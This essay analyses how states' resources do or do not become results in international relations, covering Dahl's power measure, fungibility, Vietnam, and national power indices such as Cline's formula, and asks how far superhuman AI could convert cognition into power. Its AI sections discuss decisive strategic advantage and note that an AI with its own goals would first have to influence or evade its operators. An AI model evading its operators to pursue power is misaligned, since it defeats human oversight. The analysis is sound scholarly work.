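# Power conversion, the elements of national power, and what they imply for artificial intelligence

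## Power as resources and power as results

In international relations, power is the capacity of one actor to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, or to bring about outcomes it wants. Analysts have usually estimated a state's power by counting its resources. They have done this since at least the eighteenth century, when the standard list was population, territory, wealth, armies and navies, according to David Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*. These counts often fail to predict outcomes, since rich states lose wars to poor ones and cannot get their way with small allies. Scholars have argued for decades about how resources become results and why so many never do, a question known as the power conversion problem. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies are trying to build systems that think better than people do, and nobody knows how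 much control over events better thinking would bring.

The American war in Vietnam is the usual example. The United States had overwhelming military and economic superiority over North Vietnam but lost. On 30 April 1975, two years after the last American troops left, North Vietnamese armoured units broke through the gates of the presidential palace in Saigon. This ended what Clemis (2025) describes in *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam* as a 25-year American effort to preserve a non-communist South Vietnam.

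Five days earlier Harry Summers, an American colonel on a negotiating team in Hanoi, had told his North Vietnamese counterpart that the North never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. That might be so, the other man answered, but "it is also irrelevant". The story comes from Summers himself, in *On Strategy*, and Clemis hedges by calling it "apocryphal or not". The facts behind it are on firmer ground. At the height of the war the US Army moved almost a million soldiers a year in and out of Vietnam, and fed, housed and armed them halfway round the world. In engagement after engagement, Summers writes, it threw the enemy back with terrible losses. (He was an army officer writing for the Army War College, and this is the army's view of its own record.)

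The United States had more resources than North Vietnam but lost the war. Kitchen (2026) points out in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that hardly anyone would call the United States of the 1960s the less powerful country, and uses the case to separate two mistakes. One is to confuse power with its successful exercise, so that whoever won must have been stronger. The other is to confuse power with the soldiers, money and guns that help produce it. Kitchen compares these resources to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which makes someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk depends on the drinker and the company. On this view, power is a capacity, best stated as a probability of prevailing. Resources help produce that capacity, and results are evidence of it.

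### Dahl's definition, scope and domain

Most political scientists start from Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To show why the last condition matters, Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight does have power over them.

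Dahl put this into arithmetic. Let $p_1$ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and $p_2$ the probability that B does it if A does not. The amount of A's power is then

$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Suppose a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely asks Jones to read it and the chance doesn't change, $M$ is zero, so the request gives the professor no power over whether Jones reads the book. If the professor then threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in 100, $M$ is 0.98.

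It is nearly meaningless to say that someone "has power" without specifying its scope and domain. Scope is what the influence is about, and domain is who is subject to it. The same professor has influence over reading and attendance (scope) among the students enrolled in the course (domain). The professor cannot fail Jones for voting the wrong way, which is outside the scope, or make a stranger in the library read anything, since strangers are outside the domain. A state's influence also varies by issue. In Baldwin's example, Japan may have more influence over economic questions than military ones, and North Korea the reverse.

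Scholars agree more on the ideas than on the terms for them. Dahl in 1957 used "domain" loosely to mean the resources behind power. Kitchen uses "domain" for the issue and "scope" for the people affected, but notes that others do the opposite. This section uses both terms as Baldwin does.

### Conversion and fungibility

Dahl called the resources behind an actor's power the base of that power, and described it as "inert, passive". For example, a president's right to appoint judges does not change any senator's vote until the president promises someone a judgeship. Conversion is the process of turning resources into results, and such a promise is one small part of that process.

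The process has more steps for states. *Measuring National Power* (2005), a report by Gregory Treverton and Seth Jones of RAND, an American research organisation, on a workshop held with CIA analysts, distinguishes a state's resources, the national processes that convert them, and outcomes, meaning who prevails in a particular case. Full conversion takes at least two steps. A state turns money and people into trained, supplied units, and then uses those units to change what an opponent does. In Vietnam the United States excelled at the first step but failed at the second. Some frameworks for measuring conversion stop at usable military power and don't measure outcomes.

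Saying that conversion failed in Vietnam describes the gap between resources and results but does not by itself explain it. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, complains that an analyst who blames a lack of will can make that explanation fit any outcome. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin called the general pattern "the paradox of unrealized power". He considered two explanations, that the loser converted its resources poorly or that it had the wrong resources for the task, and preferred the second.

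That rival explanation depends on fungibility, the degree to which a resource useful for one purpose can serve for others. Money in a market is the model case, since the same euro can buy a meal or a haircut. The owner of an oil field can easily turn it into a factory. Baldwin observes that a state able to deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. Guzzini gives the example of weapons of mass destruction, which are little help in getting another state to change its monetary policy. Baldwin ranked time, information and a reputation for credible threats among the most fungible political resources, but thought that none came anywhere near the fungibility of money. A resource can also become a liability, as in Baldwin's example of a mayoral candidate in New Haven who would be certain to lose by threatening voters with nuclear attack.

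### Why analysts count resources anyway

Policymakers care most about outcomes, as RAND's analysts concede, but most measures of national power measure resources. This is partly because governments have to set budgets and choose allies before they know who will win. Kitchen notes that it is more useful to identify which countries are powerful now than which were powerful in the past.

The other difficulty is that each result concerns a single issue, and results on different issues cannot be added into a total. Dahl compares himself with the New Haven police. By setting a Friday afternoon examination, he can keep on campus ten students who would rather leave town. The police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks no one can say which has more power without first deciding that the two relationships are comparable, because there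 is no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. The problem is far worse for a state with hundreds of relationships.

Resources are easier to work with than results, because steel output and population exist before a contest begins and statisticians can compare them across countries. Dahl thought studies of the bases of power indispensable, and he stated their underlying assumption, that differences in resources are very likely to produce differences in how other people respond. The conversion problem depends on when that assumption holds. Baldwin advises first saying what the resources are for. It is easier to judge whether an architect has enough raw material after asking whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. Similarly, the significance of Guatemala's resources differs between a border dispute with El Salvador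 and trade talks with the United States.

### The question about AI

Several American developers explicitly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks (Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). Writers who ask what such a system could do to the world often start from a cognitive capability list, which is a list of mental abilities, such as planning or persuasion, that an AI might use to gain power. The best-known list is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

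In Dahl's terms, every item on such a list belongs to the base of power. He counted a president's charm as a base and the exercise of that charm as a means, and an AI's skill at persuasion can be classified the same way. As with national power, the ability changes nothing unless other things are also present, which economists call complementary inputs. One of these is a connection between A and B, which Dahl made a condition of any power relation. A brilliant persuader with no way to reach the people making a decision has an $M$ of zero over that decision. Persuasion also depends on what the audience wants, since threats, as Baldwin says, do not work very well against masochists.

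Cognitive skill is a resource, but it also helps convert other resources into results. An actor with enough of it might therefore be able to acquire whatever else it needs by earning money, recruiting people or opening the necessary channels. Definitions cannot settle whether this is true. If it is, cognition is more like money, which can be used for many purposes, than like a nuclear deterrent. If it is not, a very intelligent system could still fail as the US Army did in Vietnam, where it performed its tasks well but did not achieve the intended result.

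The most extreme result is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to keep securing its preferred outcomes against all opposition. Patell and Guest, who take their wording from forthcoming work by Coates, require that the holder prevail across all levers of power and sustain the position indefinitely. In the terms above, this is power over everyone, on every matter, with no time limit. The United States had a nuclear arsenal and the world's largest economy in 1968, but it fell far short of this.

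Some writers believe that a state with sole possession of very capable AI could achieve this, in part by upsetting nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest think that claim is far from clear. The state would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could bear, which would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions, and Coates concludes that it is unlikely to do so. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly called nuclear deterrence a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on others.

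A lead in AI might even hurt its owner before it brought any benefit. Patell and Guest worry mainly that rivals who believe a decisive advantage is coming may attack to prevent it. They could do so even if that advantage were technically impossible.

### A state, a company and an AI system

People who say that AI will bring power often don't specify who will get it. It could be a state or company that holds advanced AI, or an AI system that pursues its own goals.

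A state, a company and an AI system with its own goals differ most in the resources they have besides cognition. A state has soldiers, tax revenue and the force of law. A company has capital, engineers and customers, and operates under some state's law. The RAND workshop grouped private corporations with advocacy groups and drug traffickers as non-state actors that compete with governments. An AI system with its own goals would start with none of these resources. It would run on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off, so it would first have to influence or evade its operators. A new weapon design is much less useful to a system that cannot order parts than to a state with arms factories and an army.

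In practice, the line between state and company is unclear. Patell and Guest observe that American companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI, while the government would use it against other states. But the government can buy what the companies make, and it has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also believe that the companies and the state are more closely tied than they are. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

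An AI system is a harder case for the theory. Dahl confined the power relation to human beings and the groups, offices and states they form, because he thought this was already enough to handle, so applying his definition to a machine extends it. His measure still applies easily, since a system's output can raise the probability that a person does something, and the measure does not depend on what A intends. The other half of the usual definition, the capacity to bring about outcomes one wants, is more difficult to apply because it presupposes that the system has something like wants. Whether an AI would have goals of its own is a separate question from how much it could achieve if it did, and only the second concerns conversion.

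### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on power conversion comes from several disciplines. Conceptual analysis by Dahl, Baldwin and their successors can show that inferring results from resources is invalid unless the scope and domain of the power are stated, but not how often the inference is wrong. To measure that, political scientists have tested indices of national resources against large sets of wars and disputes. These tests show how often the indices predict the outcome, but little about how any one side managed, or failed, to use its resources.

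Case histories can show the steps between resources and results. Historians can trace, decision by decision, how a strong state lost a war or a small expedition took control of an empire. But they tend to choose such cases because the outcome was surprising, so the cases are not a reliable guide to how often such outcomes occur. Weapons programmes are closer to the question about AI, especially the American offset strategies, which were attempts to make up for an opponent's larger forces with better technology. There have been few of these strategies, and the major European war that the early ones were designed for never happened.

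In persuasion experiments, unlike in historical studies, a researcher can assign the message at random and estimate something very like Dahl's $M$. But the outcome is usually a change in questionnaire answers, which is far from a change in a government's decision. Observation of AI in use provides the only direct evidence about the technology itself. But people and firms normally supply the money, access and goals, so it is hard to say how much of any result the system's own cognition produced.

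## Conceptual analysis of why resources fail to produce results

When Baldwin named the paradox of unrealized power in 1979, he had other puzzles in mind besides Vietnam. He also asked how Arab states could get away with defying the United States, and how a country as small as Israel could have so much influence on American foreign policy. In each case people had counted resources and expected the side with more of them to get its way.

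He described the two explanations in terms of card games. In the first, the loser held good cards and played them badly. People who explain defeats this way say that the Arabs had tanks but couldn't use them properly, or that the Americans had bombs but lacked the will. In the second, the loser held a strong hand for bridge when the game was poker. One of his examples of this is the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing a ship at short notice.

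### Bad play or the wrong game

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a government lost a war because it lacked skill or determination, a better one could have won with the same army. If the army was unsuited to the task, the better government would have lost too, and the remedy is to acquire different resources or choose a different aim. An ideal test would hold resources fixed and change only the leaders, then only the task. Historians almost never find cases where just one of these changed.

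Baldwin preferred the second explanation, poor fit, partly because the first, bad play, is too easy to use. He imagines an analyst who counts two-headed goats, smog and the jawbones of asses as power resources. When a country rich in all of them loses World War III, the analyst concludes that its leaders must have lacked skill or commitment. People reason in the same way, he says, when they ask how a country with so many nuclear weapons and soldiers could have failed in Vietnam. His other reason is that an analyst looking for bad play studies only A, the actor trying to exert influence, while one looking for poor fit also has to study B, the actor A is trying to influence.

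An example that Guzzini takes from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz shows why B matters. A sentry points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. The intruder may halt because he fears being shot, or because he is a soldier and soldiers obey sentries, in which case the gun made no difference. If he keeps walking and the sentry shoots him, the threat has failed, because he cared more about getting in than about staying alive. If he came wanting to die, he has got the sentry to do what he wanted. The gun is the same in every case, so nobody can tell who has power by inspecting it.

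However, the complaint about easy excuses also applies to Baldwin's preferred explanation, because after any defeat an analyst can say that the loser's resources didn't suit the task. Guzzini points out that on an approach like Baldwin's, a real resource can never fail, because whatever failed was not a resource for that task. Analysts can avoid this problem by committing to an estimate before the contest, which can then turn out to be wrong whichever explanation they favour. Baldwin asks them to state who is trying to get whom to do what, which the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout called a "policy-contingency framework", and to include the chances of poor execution and weak commitment in the estimate.

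The explanations also overlap. Baldwin treats skill as another resource, and a skill can be as specialised as a weapon. An army may be excellent at supply and artillery but poor at winning over villagers. Whether we say it used its resources badly or had the wrong ones is partly a choice of words. It is more useful to ask whether the army could have learned the missing skill in time, and what that would have required.

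Blaming a failure on weak will is also less of an excuse when analysts can estimate will in advance. They can often judge before a war which side has more at stake. Kitchen observes that a stronger but less committed actor may prevail at first and then become distracted, while the actor that cares more keeps returning to the issue.

### Why power is not like money

Baldwin argues that states have no equivalent of money. Saving for a financial catastrophe also prepares a person for smaller troubles, because money can pay any kind of bill, and having more of it is almost always better than having less. But a country that stores enough food for a seven-year famine may find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food aid, and one that makes itself economically self-sufficient may have less bargaining power in trade talks. Baldwin uses these examples to argue against worst-case planning,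 in which governments prepare for the gravest threat because that seems prudent.

Political value has no common measure, which Baldwin calls "a real-world constraint to be lived with", so a better index would not solve this problem.

Resources still differ in how widely useful they are. Baldwin's ranking, which has money, time and information near the top and hula hoops and smog near the bottom, orders them by how likely they are to work in most situations, on most people and over most issues. It was a judgement and not a measurement, and he expected other people's rankings to differ. Money appears in his argument both as the standard of perfect fungibility and as one political resource among others. In politics it is less versatile than it is in a shop, and he includes money and information among the resources that can turn into liabilities. (Whether intelligence is as widely useful as information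 is a further question.)

Liabilities are a bigger problem for resource counts than low fungibility, because a liability makes things worse, while a resource with low fungibility is only useless outside its own area. Baldwin says that nuclear weapons hinder a country that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Weapons suited to a first strike can weaken deterrence, because an opponent who fears losing its own missiles has a reason to fire first. Baldwin later added that a stockpile of arms that deters one country may start an arms race with another. In Dahl's arithmetic, $M$ is negative in such cases, so an analyst who adds points for every warhead gets the sign wrong.

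### The dispute over military force

The main opponents were realists, who see world politics as a struggle for power among states with no government above them. Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that military power matters well beyond military questions. He and Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of modern realism, also suggested that resources become more fungible as a state gains more of them. If so, a great power should convert its resources more easily than a small one.

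Baldwin replied that this confuses fungibility with quantity. Fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount of a resource. A rich person can buy more than a poor person, but not because the rich person's dollars are more fungible. He said the opposing view either misunderstood the concept or relied on logic that nobody had yet spelled out.

His reply is sound as a point about definitions, but it leaves much of the realist claim unrefuted. Baldwin accepts that countries with large economies can probably influence more people on more issues, other things being equal. The remaining disagreement is over whether a great power's wide reach comes from the versatility of each resource or from having many different kinds. The answer matters for policy because building more warships will help in a dispute over currencies if warships are versatile, but not if the reach comes from variety. In that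 case, the money would be better spent on something else.

A realist could try to supply the missing logic by arguing that resources gain new uses above some threshold. A small navy can guard only its own coast, but one large enough to protect its allies' trade as well gives those allies a reason to be accommodating on other matters. By Baldwin's definition, this still wouldn't make any single ship more fungible, but that might not matter to a government deciding how many ships to build.

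Art's second argument, as Guzzini reports it, is that it would be absurd to deny that leaders sometimes get a rough sense of one another's strength, even if nobody can measure capabilities neatly. Guzzini answers that such estimates work only because leaders share a convention about what counts as strength, and conventions can change. This seems right, but it doesn't show that force is hard to convert, since money also depends on convention and is extremely fungible. Guzzini's answer does show that the value of a resource can collapse when other governments stop believing in it.

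Baldwin and Art returned to the subject in the same issue of *Security Studies*. Baldwin wrote *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art responded with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

Their dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Baldwin proposed that analysts start by assuming that each resource works only in particular situations, and relax the assumption when they find evidence against it. He contrasted this with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who were also sceptical about fungibility but still asked for proof from those who claimed exceptions to it. Baldwin supported his proposal with Vietnam, the effect of the 1973 Arab oil embargo on American policy, and Thomas Schelling's demonstrations that a slight change of context can turn an asset into a liability. These cases justify caution about fungibility, but they are well known because they are striking, so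 they do not show how low it usually is.

### How long conversion takes

Some of the disagreement may come from unstated assumptions about time. In *Power*, Drezner (2019) argues that fungibility is low in a crisis and rises over longer periods. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, appealed to the "court of world opinion" in a televised confrontation with his Soviet counterpart. Drezner thinks this kind of influence can at best assist more immediate forms of pressure in a crisis. Over decades, ideas can change what governments want, and a state can turn wealth into an army.

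Baldwin's *Pueblo* example depends on time in this way because he specified a rescue at short notice. With a few more days, crews could have replaced the nuclear bombs with conventional ones, though bombing may still have been a poor way to recover a ship and its crew. Baldwin could therefore be right about crises and Art about longer periods. Drezner notes that Baldwin later called time crucial to fungibility too.

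A longer period also gives opponents more time. Drezner's other hidden assumption is about returns to power, meaning whether using or gathering power now makes it easier or harder to have power later. Realists mostly expect it to become harder, because other states ally against any state that grows too strong. Waltz put this as "success leads to failure". Liberal scholars expect the opposite when a state builds its advantage into international institutions, which are hard to replace. Constructivists, who study norms and identities, also expect power to reinforce itself, since people stop questioning a norm once it is established. Critical theorists think dominant norms attract resistance. A few writers, including the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun, describe a rise followed by a fall.

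Drezner based this classification on the best-known texts of each school, so it is evidence of what scholars assume rather than of what happens to states. But he points out that the schools make conflicting predictions, which researchers could test.

Kitchen gives a current example of negative returns. The United States is at the centre of the world's payment systems and has used that position to impose secondary sanctions, which punish third parties for dealing with the target. These sanctions have led to calls for other payment systems and reserve currencies. If those calls succeed, the United States will have weakened an advantage by converting it into results.

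### Power that does not come from an actor's own resources

Everything so far concerns an actor that uses its resources on another actor. Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, call this compulsory power, one of their four types. They classify power by whether it works through what actors do to each other or through the relations that make them the kinds of actors they are, and by whether the connection between actors is direct or diffuse.

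Compulsory power is direct control by one actor over another. The World Bank has this power over borrowing countries because it can shape their development policies.

Institutional power is indirect control through rules and procedures. Barnett and Duvall cite Lloyd Gruber's idea of "go-it-alone power", in which strong states set up an arrangement and weaker states join even though it leaves them worse off than before, because staying out would be worse still. The arrangement can keep favouring its founders for years, although they do not own it as they own tanks. Barnett and Duvall think one state rarely controls an institution completely. If one did, they would count the institution as that state's instrument and the power as compulsory.

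Structural power lies in positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as master and slave. A master's ability to command comes from the relationship, not from something he brought to it. The relationship can also affect what people in the lower position want, so that they accept the relationship.

Productive power works through shared meanings and categories, which no single actor controls. When governments and commentators classify a country as a "rogue" state, they change what it can do and what others may legitimately do to it, even if its army and economy stay the same.

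A count of money and weapons leaves out most of the effect of rules and reputation. A state might do better than expected for its resources because old rules favour it, or worse because others regard it as an outlaw. An analyst who looked only at resources would wrongly attribute the difference to how well the state converts resources into results.

But these wider concepts can become empty explanations. Guzzini warns that someone who says the United States won because of its structural power still has to explain how that power produced the victory, just as someone who cites its tanks does. He also discusses the objection that benefiting from a system is different from having power over it, since a free rider may benefit greatly from an arrangement it could not change or defend. He answers that the benefits still matter for understanding who rules, even if the recipients did not cause them.

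### Two fallacies

In the case of Vietnam, Kitchen separates two mistakes, which he calls the exercise fallacy (confusing power with its successful use) and the vehicle fallacy (confusing power with the resources behind it). Both distort the paradox of unrealized power. An analyst who commits the vehicle fallacy is baffled by every upset, because he defines the side with more tanks as the more powerful. The exercise fallacy makes upsets impossible by defining the winner as the more powerful side, so an analyst who commits it can't say who is powerful until the contest is over.

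If power is a probability of prevailing, as Kitchen recommends, an upset is neither baffling nor impossible. Baldwin compares a country that has a 90 per cent chance of achieving its aims in trade negotiations with one that has a 30 per cent chance. The stronger country still fails one time in ten. Suppose an analyst is unsure which kind of country they are looking at, and then sees it fail. The evidence favours the weaker kind by

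$$\frac{0.7}{0.1} = 7$$

If the analyst had good reasons beforehand to put the odds that the country was strong at 20 to 1, one failure lowers them to about 3 to 1. A second failure makes them roughly 5 to 2 against, assuming that the negotiations are alike and do not affect each other. A single lost war is therefore weak evidence about a state's power, but repeated losses in similar wars are strong evidence.

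Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, and each war happens only once. Kitchen, who distrusts single-number indices of national power, recommends simulations such as war games for studying particular relationships. He thinks leaders often misjudge what they can do with their position, even when they see the position correctly, and a game can expose the mistake before a real crisis does. The players are only imitating governments, so games are more useful for revealing an overlooked response than for estimating how likely it is.

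### What requires data

Conceptual analysis can completely settle some matters, such as whether a claim about power must state its scope and domain. Baldwin, borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Jack Nagel, likens leaving them out to saying that something "causes" without naming an effect. No data could repair such a statement, or show that a larger stock of a resource is more fungible merely because it has more uses in total.

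How fungible military force is and how often better leaders would have changed a result are questions of fact. Baldwin names two others: whether governments spend much time estimating each other's general capabilities, as Waltz asserted, and whether the unintended effects of powerful states' actions tend to harm other countries or help them. American deterrence of a Soviet attack, for instance, also protected Canada.

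To collect such data, analysts must compromise on how narrowly they define the cases. Guzzini objects that Baldwin's approach may confine them to particular instances, about which they can predict nothing. Baldwin answers that they can define scope and domain as broadly as their purpose requires. "Winning wars against other states", for example, is a specified scope with enough cases for statistical work. But it covers conquest, border defence and the suppression of guerrillas, and a resource decisive in one of these may be worth little in another.

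## Expert lists of the elements of national power

Researchers who want data on national power first have to decide which resources to count. For much of the twentieth century, they relied on expert judgement. The most influential list comes from *Politics Among Nations*, a 1948 textbook by Hans Morgenthau, who helped found modern realism. According to RAND's *“Power” and “National Power”*, numerous later theorists followed Morgenthau's approach.

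### Morgenthau's nine elements

The 1967 edition lists nine elements of national power. Five are mainly material: geography, natural resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness and population. The other four are qualitative: national character, national morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government. National character means the lasting traits of a people. National morale, which Morgenthau thought very unstable, is their determination to support the government's foreign policy.

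The division is rough. Under military preparedness, Morgenthau discusses leadership, which cannot be counted, as well as the number of soldiers. The value of natural resources also depends on society. Jablonsky (1997) points out in *National Power* that the nomads who roamed above Arabia's oil around 1900 had no interest in it.

Morgenthau warned against treating any one element as decisive, which he called the fallacy of the single factor. Jablonsky illustrates the fallacy with Brazil's huge territory, Pakistan's large population, Belgium's industry and Switzerland's first-class army, none of which made its country a first-rank power.

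Morgenthau nevertheless considered diplomacy the most important element and regarded the others as its raw material. In his account, good diplomats combine a country's assets, direct them towards chosen aims and use strengths that would otherwise lie idle. They do in peacetime what generals do in war, and can make a country more powerful than its other elements would suggest. Lebow writes in *Hans J. Morgenthau* that Morgenthau thought successful foreign policy depended more on the quality of diplomacy than on military and other capabilities.

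Diplomacy therefore differs from coal, because a state converts coal into something else, whereas diplomacy is part of the conversion. Diplomacy is also hard to judge except by its results. An analyst who rates a country's diplomats highly because the country got its way commits what Kitchen calls the exercise fallacy, and can't use that rating to explain the country's success.

Some elements can also conflict. Morgenthau expected a good government to win popular support for its foreign policy, but he writes in *Why Public Opinion Matters in the Making of Foreign Policy* that the thinking foreign policy requires can be "diametrically opposed" to what moves the public. A government that raises morale by presenting a war as a moral crusade may leave its diplomats less room to compromise.

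### Waltz's shorter list

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz listed population, territory, resource endowment, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He left out national character, morale, and diplomacy, unless diplomacy counts as competence. Lebow accuses Waltz and his followers of stripping the nuance from Morgenthau's approach in a misguided attempt to be more scientific.

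Waltz, however, needed only to count the great powers, because he thought their number shaped world politics. A rough ranking is enough for that. He insisted that a state's rank depends on all of his items together, but did not explain how to combine them.

### Cline's formula

Ray Cline, a former senior CIA analyst, put numbers on a list of this kind. Cline (1975), in *World power assessment*, proposed the formula

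$$P = (C + E + M) \times (S + W)$$

where $P$ is a state's perceived power. He published four versions, with different scales. Höhn (2011), in *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, a survey of 69 such formulas, calls it the best known of all. In the 1977 version the terms were:

- $C$, critical mass, up to 105 points: 50 for population, 50 for territory and a bonus of 5 for strategic location.
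- $E$, economic capability, up to 200 points: 100 for gross national product and 20 each for energy, minerals, industry, food grains and trade.
- $M$, military capability, up to 210 points: 100 for nuclear forces, 100 for conventional forces and a bonus of 10 for military effort.
- $S$, strategic purpose, up to 1.0: how well the government sets goals that serve its interests abroad.
- $W$, national will, up to 1.0: how much resolve it can mobilise among its citizens in support of its decisions.

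A state could have at most 515 material points and a multiplier of 2, for a total of 1,030.

Suppose one state has 200 material points and a multiplier of 1.2, while another has 300 points and a multiplier of 0.7. The first scores $200 \times 1.2 = 240$ and the second $300 \times 0.7 = 210$, so the first ranks higher despite having a third fewer resources. The second would need a multiplier of 0.8 to match the first.

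Because the formula multiplies, better strategy or stronger will adds more to the score of a state with more resources. Raising the multiplier by 0.1 adds 30 points to the state with 300 but only 20 to the state with 200. It adds nothing to a state with no resources, and a state with no strategy and no will scores zero whatever its resources.

In an additive index, a given level of an intangible adds the same amount to any state's score, whatever its other resources. The political scientists Robert Cox and Harold Jacobson published one in 1973 that scored states from 2 to 27, including up to three points for prestige. Those three points would raise Luxembourg's score as much as they would raise the United States'. Whether an intangible adds or multiplies also matters for AI, because if intelligence is purely a multiplier, a system with no other resources gains nothing from it.

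Some of the additions in Cline's formula are hard to defend. He adds strategic purpose ($S$) to will ($W$), so more of one can make up for a lack of the other. A nation with perfect will and no strategic purpose gets a multiplier of 1.0, the same as a nation with a middling amount of both. Multiplying $S$ by $W$ would better fit the idea that will is wasted without strategic purpose. He also adds military strength to the other material elements, so a state without any armed forces could still score 305 of the 515 material points.

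The three lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Morgenthau | Waltz | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Territory | Critical mass |
| Population | Population | Critical mass |
| Natural resources | Resource endowment | Economic capability |
| Industrial capacity | Economic capability | Economic capability |
| Military preparedness | Military strength | Military capability |
| National character | – | – |
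| National morale | – | National will |
| Quality of diplomacy | Competence, in part | Strategic purpose, in part |
| Quality of government | Political stability and competence | Strategic purpose |

### How Cline made the Soviet Union almost twice as powerful

In the 1975 version, which had a maximum score of 100, Cline gave the Soviet Union 67.5 and the United States 35.0, a ratio of about 1.93. In 1977 the scores were 523 and 421, a ratio of about 1.24.

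Material resources cannot account for the 1975 result. No state could have more than 50 material points in that version. If Cline had given both countries the same multiplier, the United States would have needed fewer than 26 points to finish so far behind, although it had the world's largest economy and a vast nuclear arsenal. The Soviet multiplier must have been at least

$$\frac{67.5}{50} = 1.35$$

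If the United States had close to the full 50 points, its own multiplier was only about 0.7. Which country came first therefore depended on the scores for purpose and will.

Cline based these scores on his own judgement, not data. Höhn explains that Cline marked the United States down because he saw Vietnam as a humiliating defeat caused by misguided strategy and a lack of resolve. Cline gave unrealistically high scores to Taiwan, where he had once headed the CIA station, and to South Korea, because they were committed anti-communist allies. In the 1975 ranking, Taiwan ties with Italy, and Vietnam is ahead of India. Höhn concludes that Cline calculated the numbers to promote his policy recommendations.

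Cline could reasonably treat the defeat in Vietnam as some evidence of poor strategy or weak will. But his score can't then help explain the defeat, because he based the score partly on it. He also let this one war lower the American score against every opponent on every issue.

His defence was that governments act on what they believe about each other's power, so analysts should measure perceptions. He openly described his scores as subjective, but they recorded his own perceptions, not any government's. Researchers can survey perceptions instead. Höhn compared a 1998 survey of 214 French defence industry experts with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's shares of six world totals. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the index, so for this group, an index that doesn't score national will came fairly close to perceived power.

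Cline's scores also moved abruptly between versions. Iran fell from 128 points in 1977 to 16 in 1980. It had a revolution between those years, but its territory and population had not shrunk. After the Cold War, Cline roughly halved the points for military capability and raised those for trade from 20 to 100.

Other writers kept his multiplication but changed the intangibles. In 1976 the Brazilian general Carlos de Meira Mattos added a term for persuasion to purpose and will, because the United States had failed to persuade its traditional allies to join it in Vietnam. In 1982 the Japanese scholar Yasuhito Fukushima replaced purpose and will with domestic political ability and diplomatic ability, which brought back diplomacy, the element Morgenthau favoured. The formula is still in use. *The Sino-American dispute for world hegemony* (2025), an article in a Brazilian journal, applies it to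 the United States and China.

### Comprehensive National Power

Chinese scholars have taken the most interest in Cline's approach. Since the 1980s they have developed measures of what they call Comprehensive National Power, which is meant to cover political and cultural strength as well as economic and military strength. The term, which entered official documents in 1992, covers many competing indices. Huang Shuofeng, a senior colonel at China's Academy of Military Science, built one that produced different findings from the index built by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

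The political scientist Yan Xuetong, whom Höhn quotes, attributes the appeal of Cline's formula in China to its use of multiplication, which makes "soft" power as important as "hard" power. One Chinese formula, by Hai Ping, Yun Ping and Wang Jingtao, multiplies basic resources by the sum of economic, scientific and military power, and then by the sum of political, cultural and diplomatic power. A country with almost no basic resources would score close to zero, however rich or well governed it was.

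The statistician Wang Defa instead gives each category a percentage weight. His index, published in 2006, uses 128 indicators in eight categories. Economic power has 26 per cent of the weight, technology 20 and military power 12. Political power and "national spirit" have 7 per cent each, and Wang relies on expert ratings for both. A panel improves on Cline's method because its members' personal biases may cancel out, although any biases they share will not.

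In Wang's results for 1993, the United States ranked first and the "former Soviet Union" second, about two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Canada ranked ahead of France and Britain. Höhn suggests that Canada did well because Wang's definition of power includes future potential. Future potential is worth measuring for some purposes, but it is different from what Canada could achieve in 1993.

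Other versions include fewer intangibles than the name suggests. Hu Angang and Men Honghua published an additive index in 2002 based on resources such as military spending and trade. David Kerr criticised its "relentlessly physical" view of power, and Höhn observes that the data are narrower than Hu and Men's own definition. Few countries publish statistics on intangibles, which makes them harder to include in an index than in a definition. Yan says that neither more factors nor more complicated methods have made estimates of China's power more accurate.

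### Weights and interactions

Expert lists are most useful as checklists. In the late 1930s many observers thought France was more than a match for Nazi Germany, because the French army was larger and better equipped than the one that had won in 1918. Jablonsky notes that they should have compared France with the Germany of 1939, which had adopted blitzkrieg, rather than with France's own past. An analyst working through Morgenthau's list would at least have had to ask about leadership and the quality of each army, though the answers would have had to come from elsewhere.

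The lists also agree on a good deal. Morgenthau, Waltz, Cline and the Chinese scholars all include natural resources, the economy and the armed forces, and nearly all include some measure of how well a country governs itself. This agreement is modest evidence that these things matter, though the later authors had read the earlier ones, which weakens it.

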